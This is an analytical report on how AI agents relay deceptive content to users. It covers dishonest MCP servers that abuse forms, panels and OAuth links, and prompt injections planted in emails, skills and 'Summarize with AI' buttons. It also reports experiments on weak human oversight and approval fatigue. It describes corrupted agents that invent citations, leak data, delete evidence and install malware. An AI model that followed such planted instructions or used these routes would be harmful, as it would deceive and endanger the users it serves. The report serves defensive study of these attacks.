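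A dishonest server can deceive a user with a form that follows every rule. Suppose the firm's mail server sent the bookkeeper a form reading "Norwood Print has changed banks. Please confirm the new account number", with a false number already filled in. The standard allows such default values and recommends that clients display them. A supplier's account number is not a credential, so the ban on sensitive information does not apply. The host application correctly identifies the mail server as the source of the request, and the bookkeeper, who expects mail about invoices from that server, clicks "Submit". The server could then tell the model that the user has confirmed the new details, which would give the model a seemingly excellent reason to use the false number. The bookkeeper would later see an approval request with a number that looks familiar.

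Telling users who is asking may help less when the agent itself asks the question. The Agent Client Protocol, another open standard, bases its elicitation rules on MCP's July 2026 text, but there the agent questions the user and the client must identify the agent. If an attacker had corrupted what the agent read, the label would still be accurate, but the user would see only the name of an agent they trust, with no sign that the attacker's text led to the question.

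### Why a genuine link can still be dangerous

A dishonest server could send a link to an imitation of a bank's sign-in page. The requirement to show the domain helps only if the user reads the domain and knows the right one. The specification's phishing warning describes a different attack, in which one user of an honest server targets another.

In the specification's example, Alice, the attacker, uses an honest server that needs access to an account with another company. The server produces a link for granting that access, and Alice persuades Bob, who uses the same server, to open it. Bob sees a genuine page and believes he is connecting his own account for his own use. The server does not check that the person who finished the process is the person who started it, so it attaches the access to Alice's identity, and her agent can then use Bob's account.

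None of the client's duties would protect Bob, because Alice's client displayed the domain and the consent request only to Alice. Bob might have received the link in an ordinary message, and checking the domain would only have reassured him. The specification therefore requires the server to verify that the user who opens the link is the user it made the link for. One suggested method is to send people first to a page on the server's own site. That page checks who is signed in and forwards them to the other company only if the identities match.

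A binding rule on servers helps against this attack because an honest operator has every reason to follow it. It would not stop an operator who wanted Bob's account for itself.

### Sign-in and consent pages

The page in Bob's browser belonged to a company that neither Alice nor the server controlled. Such pages usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to their account at another without sharing the password. The outside company writes the page, and the browser displays it without involving the model.

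Under MCP, the server must obtain the user's authorization directly, store the resulting access tokens and never pass them to the client. This protects the user's secrets from a corrupted model or a careless host application, but it also prevents the host application from checking what the user granted. The client receives confirmation that the user agreed to open the authorization link. Under the July 2026 revision, it must resend the original request to find out whether the server treats the authorization as complete.

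A dishonest server can send the user to a real consent page instead of forging one, then misuse the access the user grants. The page may describe the permissions accurately, but the user's reason for granting them came from the server's message. A bookkeeper who reads "Connect your mailbox so that we can match invoices to payments" may allow the server to read all mail, and the mail company's page would not show whether the server will use it for anything else.

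Users may also have to sign in to the MCP server itself, a separate process for which the standard forbids servers from using elicitation links. The server gives the client the address of the sign-in service, and Zhao and colleagues note that a malicious server can give an address the attacker controls. The July 2026 revision tightened the checks on sign-in services. If a response names the service that issued it, the client must compare that name with the one it recorded earlier. The client also must not reuse its own credentials for one service at another. These checks catch a response from the wrong service, but they don't help if the client recorded the attacker's service from the start.

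### Interactive panels

The host application draws elicitation forms, so they look like part of the application, and the server has little influence on their appearance. The MCP Apps extension removes that limit by letting a tool return a small web page, such as a dashboard, document viewer or form, which appears as a panel inside the conversation. The extension became an official part of MCP on January 26, 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement lists Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and Visual Studio Code as supporting it, so a single server can now display its own pages in several of the most widely used agent applications.

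The host application loads the panel in a sandbox, a restricted frame that cannot read the surrounding page or the user's cookies. The panel can contact only the internet domains that the server declared in advance, and the host application can log the messages the panel sends. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* concludes that host applications can safely display such panels without fully trusting the server's author. That is a reasonable claim about the software, but the sandbox does not restrict what the panel shows the user.

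Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025) list phishing and social engineering as threats in the extension's specification, *SEP-1865*, and concede that a panel can still display misleading content. They recommend that host applications clearly mark where the panel begins and ends. Other parts of the specification make this boundary harder to see. A server can request a panel with no visible border or background, and a panel can request the whole window. The host application can also pass its colors and fonts to the panel so that the two match.

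Browser developers have long experience with this problem. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, guidance from the open-source project behind Google Chrome, advises against mixing trustworthy and untrustworthy content and recommends clearly marking the untrustworthy part. The designers of MCP Apps wanted panels to blend in for a consistent look, a legitimate aim that conflicts with this advice. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* gives the host application the "final say over its own UI", so the host can resolve the conflict in the user's favor, but it is not required to refuse a borderless panel.

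Panels can also show the user data that the model does not receive. A tool's result can contain text for the model and separate data for the panel, so that thousands of table rows don't fill the model's context. A dishonest server could use this to show the bookkeeper a payment to Norwood Print's usual account while giving the model a different account number. If the bookkeeper then asked the agent about the payment, the model would answer using the number it had received.

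A panel can also add a message to the conversation in the user's role, and the host application is not required to ask for the user's consent. The panel can update the model's context for later turns too, and the host is not required to show the user the change. The model could therefore receive text from the server as though the user had typed it. This differs from agent-mediated deception, in which the agent misleads the user, because here the model is misled about what the user said.

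Elicitation forms are not allowed to ask for passwords, but the panel specification has no such ban. A panel can contain a form and send what the user enters to the server through tools hidden from the model. Host applications can require approval for tool calls that a panel starts, but the specification leaves this to them. A user who has learned that agent applications never ask for passwords in forms could therefore still be asked for one in a panel.

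### What the protocol can enforce

A dishonest developer can ignore the rules for servers and send a form asking for a password, and the standard does not require the client to detect it. Clients should check answers against the form's stated format, but this only confirms, for example, that an email address looks like one. A client could block fields labeled "password", but an attacker could evade the block by labeling the field "access phrase".

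Restrictions in the message format are stronger, because the host application can apply them without judging anyone's honesty. It can ignore a server's question that isn't tied to one of the host's own requests, show only simple fields in a form, and block a panel's connections to undeclared domains. These measures limit where and how a server can address the user, but the server can still write any text in the space that remains.

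Much depends on the application, because MCP prescribes no particular interface for prompt templates, resources or elicitation. A terminal, a code editor and a phone cannot all display the same dialog. But this means an application can comply with MCP without showing the full text of a template, marking its panels or asking the user again when descriptions change. Even the binding requirements leave room for interpretation. An application must make clear which server is requesting information, but a small gray label with a name chosen by the server might be enough.

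Developers of host applications also make mistakes. Rashidi's list of publicly disclosed flaws includes one in 5ire, a desktop application whose chat page did not safely handle content from compromised servers. Users of such an application could not rely on the boundary between the server's content and the application's own, even if the standard defined it well.

The remaining safeguard is the user's decision whether to connect a server. The announcement of MCP Apps tells users to vet servers "proactively and thoroughly" first, but Zhao and colleagues give reasons to doubt that many people can. By August 2025 more than 16,000 servers were publicly available, most of them written by community developers, and the sites that distributed them lacked robust auditing. The researchers generated malicious servers in large numbers at almost no cost, and the scanners they tested did not detect them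 reliably. The attacker they describe follows the protocol and may build the server with MCP's official development kit, so checking that the server complies with the standard would not expose it.

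## Do people notice when an agent passes on false or manipulated content?

Much of an agent's output, unlike an approval request or a form, does not require a decision from the user. The user reads a summary, a recommendation or a setup instruction and acts on it, perhaps by calling a phone number or installing a program. If the text is false, no dialog prompts the user to reconsider before acting, so the user's own suspicion may be the last safeguard.

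### False warnings in email summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a July 2025 demonstration that targeted Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can summarize Gmail messages. The recipient got an email with hidden text that looked like blank space. When they clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini ended its summary with a warning about a compromised Gmail password and a phone number to call. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* points out that the email had no suspicious links or attachments, the usual red flags.

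Google had already published countermeasures against similar attacks reported in 2024, but this one still worked. Figueroa named no victims and rated the attack's social impact as moderate. An attacker could send the email in bulk, but each recipient would have to request a summary and then believe the warning.

The security company Permiso achieved much the same with Microsoft Copilot in early 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where an employee can ask Copilot to summarize an email. The "Summarize" button in Outlook sometimes refused to process a suspicious message and sometimes ignored the planted text. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text, such as an "Action Required" notice about an unrecognized sign-in. Because all three look like the same assistant, users have no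 reason to think one is less safe than another.

In some tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put content from them into the attacker's link. A user who clicked the link to secure their account would have sent that content to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the behavior in January 2026 and finished rolling out a fix on March 11.

Permiso argues that people trust a summary panel more than the email behind it, because they have learned to distrust emails but not Copilot. This is plausible, but Permiso did not measure it. In a July notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) announced an email filter that detects content aimed at manipulating AI assistants and quarantines the clearest cases. The filter is on by default for some business customers.

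### Harmful add-ons and biased advice

Researchers demonstrated the summary attacks, but criminals have used agents to pass on false setup instructions. They targeted OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. Users extend it with skills, add-on packages that can give the agent access to tools, passwords and other system resources, as *ClawdPwned* explains. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills that appeared between January 27 and February 1, 2026. The skills imitated useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading systems, and came with convincing documentation.

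The security company Trend Micro examined 39 skills that used the agent to get malware onto the user's computer. Each skill's instructions stated that the user first had to install another program, which was the malware. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped. With the less advanced GPT-4o, the agent either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install a "driver". Once installed, the malware displayed a fake dialog asking for the user's password and sent passwords, documents and notes from the computer to the attackers.

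A user who had asked for a trading tool would have seen what looked like an ordinary setup step from their own assistant. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported that skills of this kind were installing malware on users' machines. Trend Micro does not say how many victims there were.

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, responded by screening what people published. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills between February and May 2026 that the marketplace had not blocked. Two of them used the same kind of false setup requirement. Another posed as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the list's referral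 links, which earned the publisher money. The publisher could change the list, and therefore the advice, at any time after a user had installed the skill. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

Ordinary businesses have tried something similar by hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites (Microsoft, 2026). Clicking a button sent the visitor's AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. A user who asked for a recommendation weeks later might receive one that a company had planted.

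These reports show that attackers and advertisers use agents to reach people. They count skills and planted instructions, but not the users who saw a false message and rejected it, which takes an experiment to measure.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues, who introduced the idea of agent-mediated deception, ran the largest such experiment. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace where people did realistic jobs with an AI agent that the researchers had corrupted. They recruited 329 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 303 after removing those who had rushed, ignored instructions or given poor answers. Most were young and well educated, and used AI every day or frequently. About 39% worked in IT or another technical field.

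Each participant did three of nine tasks, and the session took about 40 minutes. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work so participants would not be looking for an attack.

| The participant's task | What the corrupted agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Used an odd spelling, "Universität" for "University" |
| Choose the best job candidate | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications |
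| Write a medical report | Gave a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudged its quality and security |
| Answer a question using web sources | Stopped searching and invented citations |
| Choose a software package | Recommended a malicious one |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Mentioned the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
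| Review and answer emails | Sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Compare transport options | Added $10 to a competitor's price |

The agent ran on GPT-4o. In trials before the study, the attacks worked on this model 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant should have received manipulated output.

Each participant also received one of three warnings. A static notice appeared once, at the start, like a cookie banner. A persistent reminder placed a small icon and a warning beside each of the agent's responses. When the agent produced suspicious output, an interactive alert opened a dialog that the participant had to acknowledge before continuing.

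The researchers asked participants whether they had seen anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants who gave either answer then described what had seemed wrong. The researchers counted an attack as identified only if the description matched how the attack worked.

### What the participants noticed

Few participants reported anything, and technical professionals did no better than the rest:

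| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interactive alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Correct identification was even rarer, at 2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the interactive alert. The 2.7% applies only to the group with the weakest warning, though Li and colleagues sometimes quote it as if it covered the whole study.

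They also describe 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figures fit a count of tasks. The 183 people listed under the static notice did three tasks each, or 549 in total, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The other two rates correspond to 36 and 45 tasks out of 180 each. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed at least one attack. That is less alarming than the headline figure, but the rate per task would matter more to an attacker who needs to deceive someone only once.

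Self-reports can undercount or overcount the people who noticed an attack. A participant might see "Universität" in a cover letter, take it for a harmless slip and answer "no". Another might answer "unsure" because of a vague unease unrelated to the attack. The study had no tasks with an honest agent, so it could not measure how often participants would have reported a problem when there was none. It also did not establish how many of those who noticed something would have rejected the agent's work.

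Some attacks gave participants little chance of noticing them. The misspelling was visible in the letter, but the $10 surcharge looked like any other price, and the email agent deleted the evidence of its actions. A participant's failure to notice the surcharge reflects what the screen displayed more than the participant's judgment.

Li and colleagues call the result for technical professionals the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work but trust the process behind it. In the task about choosing a software package, technical professionals noticed none of the attacks, while others noticed 8.1%. In the code assessment, technical professionals noticed 9.1% and others 13.5%. The paper does not give the number of people behind each figure. Across the whole study, technical professionals noticed about 12% of attacks and others about 15%, a gap that could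 easily be due to chance. The data support the claim that technical expertise did not protect people, but they do not show that it made them more vulnerable.

### Automation bias and the six failure modes

Psychologists had studied this kind of error, called automation bias, long before language models. People trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Li and colleagues connect this to mental effort, since checking the output takes the effort the user wanted to avoid. They add that a fluent, confident answer makes its source seem credible, and that people trust a conversational agent as they would a colleague.

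From participants' comments, the researchers identified six patterns of thinking that let attacks through:

- *Task-focused tunneling*: the user concentrates on the job and has no attention left for security.
- *Partial verification*: the user checks the agent's first few results and trusts the rest if those look right.
- *Utility override*: the user knows about the risk but accepts it because the agent is so useful.
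- *Transparency preference*: the user takes a security warning as a sign that the system is well made.
- *Algorithmic adherence*: the user assumes that an agent that performs well is also safe.
- *Vigilance degradation*: good experiences make the user less careful over time.

A bookkeeper with 20 invoices to pay might compare the first three with the original emails, find no mistakes and skip the other 17. This partial verification is a sensible way to look for random errors, but it works badly against an attacker, who needs only one false invoice among the unchecked ones.

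Li and colleagues believe that these patterns reinforce one another. The agent proves useful, so the user checks less, sees no obvious problem and eventually leaves all judgment to the agent. The comments make this plausible. One teacher wrote that they had believed AI needed double or triple checking, "but this was just fine". However, the paper does not report how many participants showed each pattern, and a 40-minute session cannot show habits forming over months. The researchers call for studies that follow users for longer.

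Participants' self-assessments poorly predicted whether they would notice attacks. Before the tasks, 75.9% said they often or always checked AI output. People who reported frequent checking noticed 8.26% of attacks, and those who reported checking less often noticed 8.22%. Confidence in spotting AI errors made no significant difference either.

Skepticism looks more promising, but the evidence is mixed. The 85 people who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than the others (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), and more of them had encountered AI errors before. A separate analysis in the same paper found no effect of initial trust, but it did find large effects of trust during the task. Participants who trusted the output least noticed 23.19% of attacks, compared with 7.02% for those with more trust. However, participants rated their trust after seeing the output,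 so their low trust may have resulted from noticing an attack rather than helped them notice it.

A similar problem affects what Li and colleagues call the "Awareness-Action Gap". Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that people recognize risky tasks without acting any more safely. In the sample questionnaire, though, participants learn from the severity question itself that an attack took place. If the medical questionnaire worked the same way, the ratings reflect knowledge that participants lacked during the task.

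### When a warning increases trust

Participants who missed an attack often trusted AI more afterward, and the increase tended to be larger among those who had seen the persistent reminder or the interactive alert. One wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Such users seem to have taken the warning as evidence that the system was monitoring for danger.

So a warning that fails to help people could also harm them. If the bookkeeper's application displayed "AI can make mistakes, check important details" beside every answer, the bookkeeper might conclude that the developers take safety seriously, and therefore check the answers less.

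Participants' ratings of the experience should be read cautiously. The group with the interactive alert found the study the most pleasant, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people welcome useful interruptions. Within that group, however, people who missed the attacks gave an average rating of 4.59 out of 5, while those who noticed one gave 3.96. The high scores came mainly from people the alert had not helped, so a company that judged its warnings by user satisfaction could choose ineffective ones.

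### How well does the study compare the warnings?

Li and colleagues rank the interactive alert first, the persistent reminder second and the static notice last. The ranking makes sense, given that only 24% of participants in the static group noticed the notice. But the paper reports inconsistent group sizes. According to its methods section, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, and the paper does not explain the difference.

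The percentages match the second set, so the researchers probably analyzed those groups. In that case, it is unclear how people ended up in each group. The researchers might have run the static notice on a large group first and added the others later, or they might have moved people between groups after the fact. Either would weaken the comparison, because the groups could differ in more than the warning they received. They differed at least in occupation, since technical professionals made up 48% of the group with the persistent reminder but only 35% of the group with the interactive alert.

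It is also unclear whether tasks were assigned at random. The paper says they were, but an appendix states that the set containing the medical and coding tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds.

If the groups were nonetheless comparable, the gap between the static notice and the two stronger warnings is too large to be due to chance. The gap between the reminder and the alert, nine tasks out of 180, could be due to chance. The study is therefore some evidence that a warning during the task works better than one at the start, but little evidence that interrupting users works better than reminding them.

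The interactive alert also makes the results harder to interpret. It appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so it pointed to the problem that participants could later report. Some may have answered "yes" or "unsure" because of the alert rather than anything they had noticed themselves. A real product could copy this design only if its software could detect the deception, and software that did so reliably could block the output instead. It is striking, then, that participants reported nothing unusual in 75% of the tasks even with the alert.

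The alert helped most where checking was easy. Compared with the static notice, it raised the rate of noticing from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel prices and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and make the suspicious detail easy to verify. These figures come from small subgroups, but the explanation fits what the screens displayed. A warning can prompt a person to look again, but that helps little if nothing on the screen would expose the error.

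More than 90% of the participants who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future. The researchers therefore propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" for training, but they did not test whether anyone's behavior changed.

### What happens when people watch an agent work?

HAT-Lab's participants saw mainly what their agents produced. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who could watch an agent's every step. The deception came from dark patterns on the websites the agent visited. These are interface designs that manipulate people, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing.

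The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They recruited 22 people, who did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation. To oversee Operator, participants watched a recording of it at work, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping the rest.

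Tang and colleagues' results show that participants overseeing the agent were less likely to fall for the dark pattern than participants working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, not 14 as they write. In four tasks, everyone avoided the pattern both alone and with the agent. In the other two, participants fell for it more often with the agent.

Much of the improvement came from Operator itself. In an earlier phase of the study, it did the same tasks unsupervised and avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns. If the recordings showed similar behavior, participants only had to let the agent continue. For example, one site added an extra item to the shopping cart. When working alone, 70% of participants avoided buying it, compared with 100% when overseeing Operator, which had also avoided it unsupervised.

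In the other five tasks, Operator had stopped to ask the user for confirmation. These are the best test of what the human contributed:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
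| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

People did better with the agent than alone in four of these tasks. Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm. The question seems to have made them look at a box they would otherwise have skipped. But at least half of them still fell for three of the five patterns. Many considered compulsory registration normal, so they saw no reason to object when asked to confirm it.

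Participants avoided more dark patterns when overseeing the agent than when working alone, but they showed no matching gain in awareness. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The researchers counted this as avoiding the dark pattern, whether or not the participant had noticed the pattern. Such caution would help against an agent that behaves oddly, but it would help less against the attacks in HAT-Lab, where the manipulated output usually looked like the result the user had asked for.

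Oversight also had drawbacks. Several participants ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had picked, a narrowing of attention much like the tunneling in HAT-Lab. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the site and realized the bags might be too small. Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which took effort they could have spent examining the website.

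Unlike HAT-Lab, the study compares people with an agent to people without one. Overall, people did better with the agent, whereas automation bias alone should have made them do worse. But this was the most cautious of the six agents the researchers had tested, and nobody had corrupted it. People who rely on a good agent benefit from its good decisions, but the same reliance becomes dangerous when an attacker controls what the agent reads.

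The study had only 22 participants, and each figure in the table is based on roughly a dozen of them or fewer, so one person's choice can change a figure by about ten percentage points. Participants also had no money of their own at stake. When asked what they would delegate in real life, they were happy to let an agent fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to make financial decisions themselves.

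## Why do people check approval requests less carefully over time?

Tang and colleagues' participants almost always looked closely when Operator asked them to confirm an action, but it asked only a few times. Programmers who use Claude Code may get dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands. When people must answer so many requests, they check them less carefully, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's announcement includes an experiment that tried to measure this effect.

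### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approval requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

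Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, which can allow or block actions in the user's place. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check allowed. By these figures, 110 commands would have got past both the testers and the check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue might explain this drop, but it cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their usual work.

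The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than it looks, because the two figures describe different people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had answered 50 requests before it appeared may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers chose at random when to show the command.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that contains the automated check and published the experiment while announcing that the check would become the default. The announcement does not list the commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also omits how often the testers and the check refused harmless commands in the study. The 89% means little without that figure, because anyone who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The software developer Willison (2026) nevertheless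 accepts the finding about people, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real", and points out that the check would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. People seem to adjust their care to the setting. For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about approval requests. Of these, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command in a disposable environment might have refused it on a company's live system. The 13.6% may therefore understate how careful people are at work.

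### Approval requests in everyday work

In Anthropic's usage data, people working on real projects approve 97% of Claude Code's approval requests for single actions, up from 93% in an earlier count that Salerno and colleagues cite. This alone is not evidence of carelessness, because a careful person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but refuse only 3% of single requests, and infers that people click through single requests by reflex. Users evidently do read the plans, though they may reject one because they want a different feature or a simpler design. The two percentages show that people will refuse an agent's proposal when they have a reason to, but they don't measure how well people look for danger in plans or single requests.

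Settings files offer clearer evidence that users want fewer approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval requests.

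In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about approval requests over time. When asked another question, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve them by default. One interviewee's reason was that answering a request every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". People may not remember or admit how often they skip reading, so the true share who have become less careful could be higher.

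These habits have contributed to accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request displayed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some cases involved both.

Experienced users may check requests less carefully because they supervise their agents in another way. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although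 The Decoder says the difference is not large. Someone who watches the agent's progress and steps in when it goes wrong may catch more ordinary mistakes than someone who answers 200 separate requests. Watching and stepping in works less well against an attack that takes effect at once, such as a command that sends passwords to a stranger.

### Do reviewers relax, or does the code improve?

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to find out whether they change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Agents submit this code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back for changes. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

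Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. The contrast is larger between the first and last tenths of the reviews:

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
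| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

(The paper's text also gives 11.2% and 5.6% for the two halves, but its table shows that they belong to the tenths.)

Approvals may instead have risen because the agents improved. Their makers updated all four main agents during 2025, and reviewers should approve more code when it is better. Yu and colleagues give several arguments against this explanation, some stronger than others.

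They point first to human-written code in the same projects. Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. But the same pattern would appear if agents' code had improved and human code had not, so the comparison does not establish whether reviewers checked agents' code less carefully. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, but this does not rule out improvement, because code can improve without getting shorter.

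The decline in comments is similarly ambiguous. Reviewers who began approving changes more often also wrote fewer comments, which Yu and colleagues interpret as less inspection. But better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and people usually have fewer objections to changes they approve.

A stronger argument compares the effect of a reviewer's experience with the effect of the date. If the agents' progress explained the trend, approvals should depend more on the date of the review than on how many reviews the person had already done. In separate models for each of 343 reviewers, approvals rose with experience for 65% of them, but with later dates for only 46%. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but it is not conclusive, because each person's experience grows as the months pass and the two effects are hard to tell apart. Reviewers might also have legitimately learned which kinds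 of agent code they could trust.

The increase was clearest among people who reviewed GitHub Copilot's code, at 9.1 percentage points. For the other three agents, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half, perhaps because pull requests were piling up. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better code could explain the trend, but they had no measure of quality. Distinguishing better code from habit would require checking whether the approved changes contained more defects later on.

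Even in the last tenth of reviews, the approval rate was far below 97%. Pull requests arrive less often than approval requests and do not stop the reviewer's work, so reviewers may be able to decline to approve them with little inconvenience. The study shows a possible drift in a setting that encourages careful reading, unlike the one in which approval requests interrupt people.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

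People check requests much better when they expect threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three. Some of the players who caught every threat did so partly by blocking everything. Players blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time.

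The game is weaker evidence about everyday work, because players knew they were looking for threats and about 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed more threats toward the end of a game than in the middle, but they were also running out of time.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar result in a calmer setting, among 34 people without software backgrounds. Each participant approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants approved 96 of the 238 requests for these excessive actions, even though the requests described every action honestly and in plain language.

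| Study | How common the bad requests were | Share of them approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 86.4% |
| Wauters | About 34% of commands | About one in three |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 40.3% |

The studies differ in too many ways for rarity to explain the whole gap. The excessive actions in Yan's study were milder than a dangerous command, and some participants may have wanted them. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

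Psychologists have isolated the effect of rarity in simpler tasks. People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. To find out why, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other objects. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

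Reading a command is different from searching an image, but for approval requests it also matters whether users stop reading them or keep reading and need ever stronger grounds to refuse. Users who stopped reading would lose the ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, while users who needed stronger grounds would refuse fewer of both. Anthropic's figures cannot show which happened, because they do not include how often testers refused harmless commands early and late in the session.

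### A worked example: one million requests

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many approval requests are dangerous. If the figure were one in 1,000, for example, one million requests would include 1,000 dangerous ones and 999,000 harmless ones.

If users caught dangerous requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would refuse 136 and approve 864. Users refuse 3% of all requests, which comes to 30,000. Dangerous requests would therefore make up 136 of 30,000 refusals, or about 0.45%. The general formula is:

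share of refusals that are dangerous = *p* × 0.136 / 0.03

Here *p* is the assumed proportion of all requests that are dangerous (the base rate). The share would be about 4.5% if *p* were one in 100, and about 0.045% if it were one in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that a rate measured in an experiment holds in ordinary work.

Under the first set of assumptions, a user who answers 100 requests a day would see one dangerous request every ten days. The user would refuse about three requests a day, nearly always for reasons unrelated to security, and would stop a dangerous one about once every 74 days.

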